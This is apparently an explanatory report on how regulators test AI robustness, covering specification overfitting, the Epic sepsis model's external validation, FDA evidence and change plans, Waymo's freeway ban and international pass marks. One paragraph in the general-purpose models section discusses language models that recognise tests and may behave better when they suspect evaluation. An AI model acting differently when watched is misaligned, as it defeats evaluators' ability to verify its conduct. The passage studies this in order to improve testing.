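If an audit flags 40% of tasks, detects 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the estimated share of faulty tasks is (40 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 37.5%. The actual estimates were about 37% for a November 2025 version of one benchmark and 27% for the other. With so many faulty tasks, a system could reach a pass mark of 90% by reproducing the errors. An authority would need to audit a benchmark before using it to approve or reject products.

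### Specification overfitting

Once a score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. Roth and colleagues call it specification overfitting when a system improves on a specified metric but gets worse at its main task, on another metric, or in the property the metric is meant to measure. If a standard tested X-ray tools only on artificial blur, a company could train its tool heavily on blurred images, pass the test, and sell the tool even though it had become less sensitive on images from a new scanner.

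Several experiments show that this can happen. In tests on video frames, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist attacks lost less accuracy than expected when the picture changed slightly. But on one of the two video tests, ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than those without such training. Under a rule that rewarded only a small drop in accuracy, the less accurate classifiers would have ranked higher. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a model specialised by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The model performed best on data similar to its training data, but on the data that differed most it performed worse than the version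 without reinforcement learning.

Other results show that targeting a metric does not always do harm. In the ImageNet-C study, a standard contrast adjustment reduced ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7% to 74.5% and also slightly lowered its error on clean photographs. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificial blur improved performance on real blurry photographs. Such gains are more likely when the required test closely resembles the conditions of use, which is an argument for choosing tests by application.

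Nobody knows how common specification overfitting is, partly because researchers often don't look for it. In the survey by Roth and colleagues, 16 of the 62 papers that tried to improve an additional metric contained no analysis that could have revealed it. Only two of the 74 papers surveyed both checked other metrics and studied the main task in detail.

One of those two, on predicting cardiovascular disease, advised against building a fairness measure into training, because this typically did not improve the model. It recommended making the predicted risks accurate for each patient group and adjusting decision thresholds afterwards. As a more general safeguard, Roth and colleagues suggest evaluating systems on metrics that developers have not optimised. For X-ray tools, a standard could specify public blur and noise tests while the authority kept a changing set of hospital images private.

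### General-purpose models

A large language model has no single task like the X-ray tool's, and its users phrase the same request in countless ways.

Some evidence on sensitivity to wording comes from older models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each to particular tasks 20 times with different random seeds. Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the versions differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

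The researchers revealed such differences by changing a few words. In a related task, they had models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". If a model gives 0.80 for the man and 0.65 for the woman, the gap of 0.15 indicates an association between doctors and men that the sentence doesn't justify. The method can still be used to test current models, although the figures from BERT do not apply to them.

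Artificial changes in wording may be as poor a guide to how a system handles natural variation as artificial changes to photographs. Taori and colleagues cite language research in which robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones. A company that tested a chatbot with random misspellings would therefore still need to test it on messages from real users.

Each existing benchmark covers part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining several, including difficult questions written by people, altered versions of standard language tasks, and attempts to bypass the restrictions on models that process images. They suggest starting with broad tests of ability and adding adversarial variants, so that evaluators can tell whether a model fails because it lacks robustness or skill.

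However, a model without a single intended purpose has no obvious list of conditions to test. Ten tasks, five languages, four ways of phrasing each request and three software set-ups already make 600 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% in each would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 1.8 million tests in total. The software set-up matters because it may add instructions, supply documents or act on the output, so a model that works well in one product may not in another.

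The overall score would also depend on how much each task counted. Suppose one model scores 95% on summaries and 75% on translations, while another scores 88% on both. The second model wins by 88% to 85% if the tasks count equally, but the first wins by 91% to 88% if summaries make up 80% of the total. Neither weighting is correct for every user. If the X-ray company used a language model to draft reports, it could find out which model works better for it by testing the complete product on its own customers' wording, languages and software.

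Leading models now also often suspect that they are being tested, and some mention this in their written reasoning. This does not prove that they behave differently in use. But if a model does, adding more cases that look like tests will not reveal the difference. Suppose a model follows a privacy rule in 99% of the cases it takes for tests and 90% of the others. An evaluator who ran 10,000 cases that all looked like tests to the model would get a precise estimate of 99% and miss the lower rate in other cases.

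Evaluators could give the model the same task with and without signs of testing, much as D'Amour and colleagues changed the words in a sentence. They could also compare test results with a sample of real use, provided users' privacy is suitably protected. Matching results would be reassuring for the tasks compared, although a model might recognise even a well-disguised test. Any claim that such a model behaves robustly in use must therefore include evidence from after release.

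### What a regulator can infer from a pass

Passing a robustness test is evidence of how the tested version performs on the metric used, in conditions like those in the test. Passing a blur test is therefore weak evidence of how the X-ray tool will perform on a new scanner.

Passing at new hospitals is better evidence, especially if the authority chooses them at random. Even then, a few hospitals cannot establish a claim about all of them. Suppose the tool would fall short at ten of the fifty hospitals that want to buy it. If the authority tested it at five of the fifty, chosen at random, the chance of finding no problem would be

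(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 31%.

This assumes that each hospital's test gives the right verdict. If the company chose the five hospitals itself, the authority could not calculate such a figure.

One reliable failure disproves a claim that a tool works in every hospital, but failure on an artificial test is less conclusive. Roth and colleagues cite later researchers who argue that ImageNet-C often underestimates robustness, because it tests a system as if it had no information about a corruption, even after the system has processed many images with it. A hospital, however, could adjust its tool to a new scanner after the first few hundred images.

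Under the EU's approach, passing a test can also have legal effects. Roth and colleagues expect that compliance with a harmonised standard will make it harder for people harmed by a system to establish liability. They also note that a standard covering only part of a legal requirement does not create a full presumption of compliance. A standard that tested only artificial corruptions should therefore state that limit, so the X-ray company would still have to provide separate evidence about new hospitals.

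## Medical AI: performance in new hospitals and the regulators' response

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of how AI performs outside its developer's data, because researchers can compare a system's predictions with what later happened to patients. The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

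### The Epic sepsis model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

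The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with sepsis above others, was only 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in receiving antibiotics.

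The change of hospital does not explain all of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team counted patients who met federal surveillance criteria or who had diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs. The same patient could therefore count as a sepsis case in one analysis and not in the other.

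Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754, including people without sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied far more between sites than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the model have produced AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

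### What changed afterwards

Epic released a second version in November 2022. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients, and Epic addressed several criticisms of the original. One was that the original used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could reflect what they had already noticed.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated sepsis model in live use at four health systems, covering 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. Each health system had adjusted the model beforehand.

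| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, but the best cut-off score varied widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

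The last row of the table matters because Epic advises against relying on a patient's first-hour scores when there is no blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

False alarms also remained common. Depending on the site, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours.

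The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist hospitals, where patients had more complex conditions and sepsis more often began after admission. Those differences may explain the worse performance, but the sites also differed in other ways, and an observational study cannot separate the causes. The study did not test whether the model saved lives.

The original version remained in use despite its poor results. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version.

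### The evidence behind authorised devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask for evidence before a company sells AI software that counts as a medical device. The FDA has authorised about 1,600 such devices, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Most came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

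Few of these devices have evidence that they help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reviewed every device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. The researchers used automated searches to find published studies and links in the FDA's summaries to find trials, so they may have missed some. Showing that a device improves patient outcomes also requires more than showing that it is robust. A good study of the X-ray tool's sensitivity at twenty hospitals would be strong evidence of robustness even if it did not measure patient outcomes.

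But many devices also lack public evidence of that kind. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that companies reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices at the time of authorisation, and stated that they had done none for a quarter. Most of the studies were retrospective, meaning they used existing records, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and only a quarter covered age groups, so a buyer often could not check worst-group performance.

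Testing at several sites is the evidence most relevant to a new hospital. An earlier manual review of 130 devices found few multi-site studies and few prospective ones, which follow patients from the start of the test. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) used a language model to extract the same information. The model correctly identified 90% of the devices with multi-site tests and 85% of those without. If 20% of devices had multi-site tests, a model with those error rates would put the share at 30% (0.9 × 20% + 0.15 × 80%), so its totals would need correcting.

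The FDA now recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. A company could follow this advice and still test its tool only at large teaching hospitals.

### Recalls and unrecorded failures

Recalls are one way to check whether weak evidence before sale leads to problems later. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation.

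| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one. But the difference shrank considerably when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%), so the ranges largely overlapped. Whether the device included hardware was a much stronger predictor. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

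Recalls are also a poor measure of robustness. The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected outputs. A drop in sensitivity on a new scanner could be reported as any of these, or go unreported if staff attributed it to a difficult case.

Ren and colleagues also searched an American database of problem reports, as well as safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that companies recalled. The search may have missed reports that used different product names, but the figures show that an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. If the X-ray tool missed pneumonia and the radiologist found it an hour later, staff might not think to report the delay.

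### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A company that discovers a weakness may want to retrain its tool, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version.

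The process set out in the FDA's 2024 text works as follows:

1. The company lists a limited number of specific changes. It says whether people or software will make them, how often, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
2. For each change, it describes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the acceptance criteria.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
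4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If problems with the plan remain, the FDA may authorise the device without it.
5. When the company makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company records the results, updates the information for users where necessary and releases it without a new application.

The changes can include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a group within the population it already covers. The company proposes a pass mark for each change, and the FDA decides whether it is good enough to keep the device safe and effective. The FDA does not set a general pass mark.

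A plan for the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Planned change | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more images from the five approved scanners | New images from hospitals that supplied no training data | At least 90% sensitivity at every hospital and at most 15% false flags |
| Accept images from a sixth scanner | New images from that scanner, and a repeat test on the other five | The same on all six, with no more than a one-point loss of sensitivity on the original five |
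| Adjust the cut-off score at one hospital | Diagnosed cases from that hospital that played no part in choosing the cut-off | The same at that hospital |

If the tool reached only 86% on the sixth scanner, the company could keep selling the existing version while it worked on the new one. But releasing the new version under the plan would be a deviation, and the FDA could respond by seeking an injunction or seizing the product. Extending the tool from adults to children would probably need a new application, because the FDA considers most changes to a device's approved uses too hard to assess in advance.

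The guidance is not binding, but a company that uses an authorised plan must follow that plan. The company and the FDA agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the result. This solves part of the problem with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, under which the provider chooses its own threshold and an authority may object only later.

The main limitation is that a plan covers only changes to the device. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the company doesn't change the device, no test follows unless someone notices that performance has fallen.

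### Monitoring without a prompt diagnosis

The FDA has not finished its guidance on how companies should monitor for such a fall. In January 2025 it published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle, including how companies should describe their monitoring plans. The guidance was on the FDA's lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. In October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the following twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

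The FDA has not settled how to monitor AI medical devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) noted that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger closer evaluation, and how companies and hospitals define and respond to a decline in performance. It proposed no triggers of its own and stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring again, this time for devices that use generative AI.

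The underlying difficulty is that a hospital may not learn the correct diagnosis until late. A radiologist eventually reads every image that the X-ray tool sorts, but may miss the same faint cases as the tool. A firmer diagnosis may take weeks, or never come if the patient recovers at home. In the meantime, the hospital can monitor the tool's inputs, such as image brightness and patients' ages, and its outputs, such as the share of images it flags.

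In the earlier example, the tool flagged 141 of 1,000 patients on the usual scanner and 111 of 1,000 on a new one, where it missed 15 cases of pneumonia instead of 4. If the hospital examines 1,000 patients a month, the share flagged on the usual scanner would usually vary by chance between about 11.9% and 16.3%. An alarm set to go off outside that range would detect the new scanner in its first month about 80% of the time. It would also go off in about 5% of ordinary months, or two or three times a month across fifty hospitals.

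This method can also fail completely. If the tool missed the same 15 cases but wrongly flagged 106 other patients instead of 76, it would flag 141 in total, as before. To detect these errors, the hospital needs diagnoses. It could ask a second radiologist, who does not know the tool's results, to reread a random sample of unflagged images. But 100 such images from the new scanner would contain fewer than two missed cases on average, and about one sample in six would contain none, so the hospital would have to combine several months of samples.

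Sepsis is even harder, because the definition in the 2026 study depends partly on what doctors do. Patients counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis would never appear as a missed case. Alerts can also make themselves look correct if they prompt doctors to order the tests and drugs that cause a patient to be recorded as a case.

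Wong and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new version arrived. They also measured the model using only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an antibiotic order, and the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. These checks make the comparison between versions more credible, but they cannot identify patients whose sepsis both the model and the doctors missed.

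The response should therefore depend on what the evidence shows. A new scanner or an unusual share of flagged cases is a good reason to investigate a tool but a poor reason to withdraw it, since the change may be harmless. Confirmed sensitivity below the agreed minimum is a reason to restrict the tool until the company has fixed it. The hospital and the company should agree in advance who decides on a restriction and how quickly, because both have reasons to wait for more data.

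### Testing at each hospital

The sepsis results are a strong argument for local validation, or testing a system on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. Wong and colleagues recommend it and note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without it. A hospital could have learned little from a national average of 0.65 about whether its own figure was nearer 0.47 or 0.83.

The objection to local testing is that many hospitals cannot do it well. The four health systems in the 2026 study each had between 1,345 and 2,326 sepsis cases. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year and MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2% would have about 110, fewer than the 139 positive cases that the X-ray company needed for a margin of five percentage points. Adjusting a model locally makes the shortage worse, because the cases used to tune it cannot also be used to test it fairly. Hospitals would also need staff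 to confirm diagnoses and analyse the results. Those without such staff are probably the least likely to publish a validation or notice a failure, so the published studies may give too favourable a picture.

Hospitals can reduce the cost by sharing the work. The four health systems used the same definitions and methods, but each analysed its own data and they combined only the results, so no patient records left any site. Smaller hospitals could do the same with others that have similar patients and equipment, although the combined figure might hide a problem at one of them.

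They could also run a new tool silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that alerts could not influence the diagnoses. This works best before a hospital first adopts a tool. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of the sepsis model silently, because the hospitals already depended on alerts for patient care.

A full study at every hospital is therefore hard to justify, but so is skipping local checks. Every hospital could confirm that its scanners are on the approved list, run the tool for a few weeks without showing clinicians the results, and compare the share of scans it flags with the share at similar hospitals. Large hospitals could measure the tool's sensitivity themselves, and small ones could do so in groups. Any hospital with unusual results, even a small one, would need its own study, and every hospital would need to repeat the check after replacing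 a scanner.

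## Driverless cars and aircraft: limits on where a system may operate

Regulators of driverless cars and aircraft often address robustness by limiting where a system may operate. The developer declares an operating domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system can handle, and the regulator permits it to operate only in those conditions. An early permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Waymo run a commercial robotaxi service in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, but not in Los Angeles. Its cars could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph and could drive in rain and light fog, but not in dense fog.

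### How a declared domain narrows the question

A declared domain lists the conditions in which a system must be safe, instead of requiring safety under every change in conditions, which is impossible. The list fixes D in the earlier definition of robustness. If it covers two kinds of road, three kinds of weather, and day and night, a company can test all 12 combinations.

After a failure, the domain also helps identify what went wrong. If a car with the early permit crashed in light fog, which the permit covered, its developer had overestimated how well it drove in those conditions. If it crashed in dense fog, the developer would have to explain why it was driving in conditions the permit excluded.

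Limiting where a system may operate leaves two problems. Unforeseen events can happen inside the domain, and a list of roads and weather does not cover a mattress in the middle lane or a police officer waving traffic back. The system can also leave the domain without detecting that it has. Fog thickens gradually, so a car has to estimate how far it can see and find a safe place to stop. If it stops at the first sign of mist, it blocks traffic, and if it waits too long, it drives without being able to see the road ahead. Software can more easily enforce the X-ray tool's limit to five scanner models, because image files normally record which scanner produced them. But it could not detect from the file that a hospital had started to count fainter shadows as pneumonia.

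### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public robotaxi rides on freeways in late 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into active work zones. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars in June. At the end of July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the rides would resume within days, with software updated to handle construction and emergency closures better.

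The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

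On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway by restricting the company's existing permits for commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It told KQED that the incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions imposed after similar incidents on 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

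The same day, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its service on surface streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continued.

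Waymo later issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had fixed that software before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

The California ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions". According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. These terms identify the changes the cars must withstand, but the DMV has not published a timetable or a pass mark, such as a maximum number of incursions per thousand closures. On 30 November, Planetizen's *Waymos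 are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways.

The cars were already supposed to stay out of closed lanes, but they had failed to recognise closures reliably. A limit works only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies, so the DMV used a boundary that Waymo can enforce with a map instead of banning the cars only from closed lanes. This restriction is much broader than the fault, since most freeway miles have no closure. On the San Francisco Peninsula, passengers lose a route that had shortened journeys of 45 minutes or more.

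Even so, the restriction left most of the service running. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes similar powers to limit how many vehicles a company operates and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A regulator that could only approve or ban a whole service might hesitate to act on 11 incidents that injured no one.

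### How a good average can hide a rare failure

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over those miles.

The closed-lane incidents do not contradict these figures, because they injured nobody and so would not have counted as injury crashes. The autumn incidents also happened after the period ended. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, so the comparison gives little information about freeways.

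Even if closures did cause injuries, the average might barely change. Suppose that one mile in a thousand passes a closed lane, and that the cars have 50 injury crashes per million of those miles but 0.67 per million elsewhere. The overall rate would be

0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.72 per million miles.

That is still 81% below the human benchmark, although the cars would be about 75 times as dangerous near closures as elsewhere.

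Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes varies widely by city and type of collision. It is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions. These figures count crashes regardless of fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million earlier miles, counting all crashes serious enough to report to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

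The data also cannot support claims about driving conditions they do not include. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the dataset drove only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas in Waymo's analysis gets much snow, but the company now offers rides in Denver, where snow is common.

Waymo's reassuring figure for construction zones has the same weakness. In May, the company told Fox Business (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) that its cars passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day. If that was still true in the autumn, the 11 incidents over 40 days amounted to about one in 36,000 encounters. But most of those encounters were probably on ordinary streets. To judge the freeway software, the DMV would need to know how many closed freeway lanes the cars encountered and how often they stayed out of them.

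A critic could object that the ban might lead to more deaths, because some passengers will switch to human drivers, who crash more often. This is a serious argument for not restricting the surface-street service. The argument is weaker for freeways, because Waymo's public comparison has no human benchmark for them and one car at speed could hit several road workers.

### Miles, scenarios and safety cases

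Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule described earlier, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse takes

−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

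without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer about 11 billion.

Fleets have since grown. At the same pace, Waymo's 4,488 cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months, but 11 billion miles would still take about 11 years. After a major software update, miles driven with the old version count as evidence only if the company can show that the new version is at least as safe.

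Rare conditions make road testing even slower. If a car encounters a closed freeway lane once in 10,000 miles, it must drive 30 million miles to encounter 3,000 closures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not rely on test driving alone before selling their cars, and called for other methods.

One of these is scenario testing. On a track or in a simulator, a company can stage 3,000 closures in a short time and vary the cones, signs, lighting and traffic. It can also repeat them all after each update. But someone has to think of each scenario, and a simulated cone may produce different sensor readings from a real one that is dirty and lying on its side.

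Developers bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for freeways might claim that the car stays out of closed lanes. Narrower claims would support this one, for instance that the car recognises cones and ramp signs, receives notice of planned closures, and stops safely when unsure. Each would need its own evidence, so a reviewer could find the weakest claim.

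Waymo says it uses a safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to decide whether a version is "safe enough" to release. It uses the crash figures as a check afterwards, which is sensible because a company can't wait for crashes before deciding. But the developer writes the safety case and may be wrong about its own software. Waymo returned to freeways in July believing it had improved how its cars handled construction zones, but within about three months they were entering closed lanes again. A regulator therefore needs to see incidents without injuries too, and to decide in advance how many would trigger a review of the safety case. California's new rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A car that drove smoothly into a closed lane would appear in those reports only if someone classed the error as a system failure.

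### Pass marks in Britain, the UN and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, which makes the operating domain legally binding.

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's 82% figure uses that average, so it does not directly show whether its cars meet the British standard. The company also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The difference between the two standards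 would matter in London, where Waymo plans to launch.

UN Regulation No. 157 defines a careful driver's performance in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a vehicle cutting in ahead, one model in the regulation assumes that a competent driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The system must avoid any cut-in crash that the modelled driver could avoid.

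The regulation also treats roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles as unplanned events, for which the system must prompt the driver to take over. That would have dealt with both kinds of incident in California if the system had detected them and a driver had been there, but a robotaxi without a driver needs another solution.

China combines tests with narrow permissions. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems that would require cars to pass track tests, road tests and a review of their documents. The draft covers systems that a human driver supervises, so passing it would not qualify a car to drive without supervision. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two models of more automated cars. One was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on named roads in Chongqing, and the other at up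 to 80 km/h on named expressways in Beijing.

| | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | As safe as careful and competent human drivers | Law since May 2024; in June 2025 the government planned pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision | In force since January 2021 at up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 at up to 130 km/h |
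| Chinese draft on driver assistance | Set track and road tests, plus a document review | Published September 2025, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 |

The UN also scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation that would cover driverless vehicles and require a safety case.

The British phrase can apply to any road or hazard, but somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done. The UN model gives a clear answer when another car cuts in, but it doesn't cover a police officer's hand signals. A fixed set of tests is the easiest to enforce, but it is also the easiest for companies to prepare for, as with image benchmarks. Regulators could combine all three, using the British phrase for cases that the UN model and the tests don't cover.

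### Learned systems in aircraft

Aviation starts from a much stricter standard. Long-standing rules for large aircraft require that any failure that would cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so designers combine tests with backups and independent monitors so that an error in one component does not bring down the aircraft.

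In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on applying this approach to machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without human oversight. Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that helps pilots find the runway. In outline, it would have to:

1. Declare the domain, including distance from the runway, angle of approach, light and visibility.
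2. Show that its training and test data cover that domain. Low sun and a wet runway may each be common in the data, for example, while the combination is missing.
3. Provide evidence of stability. Small changes to the training data should not produce a very different model, and small changes to an image should not move the runway's estimated position very far.
4. Test the system in adverse conditions, such as at the edges of the domain.
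5. Monitor the inputs in flight, and warn the crew when they fall outside the domain.

The third step would make a company more likely to discover, before approval, the hidden differences between near-identical models that D'Amour and colleagues found.

The fifth step is hard to do well. Suppose one landing in 1,000 falls outside the domain, and a monitor detects 99% of those but also raises a false alarm on 1% of landings inside the domain. In 100,000 landings it would give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct, and pilots might start to ignore them. A simple check of altitude or visibility would cause fewer false alarms, but would miss an unusual combination of individually normal values.

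EASA's guidance is not binding. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications based on it, partly to reflect the AI Act, and took comments until February 2026.

### Hiring, credit and general-purpose assistants

Parts of this approach also apply to other high-risk systems. A lender could declare that its credit model covers loans of up to €20,000 to employed adults with at least two years of credit history, while unemployment is between 3% and 7%. Software could check most of these limits. If unemployment reached 8%, the lender would have to send applications to staff until it had retested the model.

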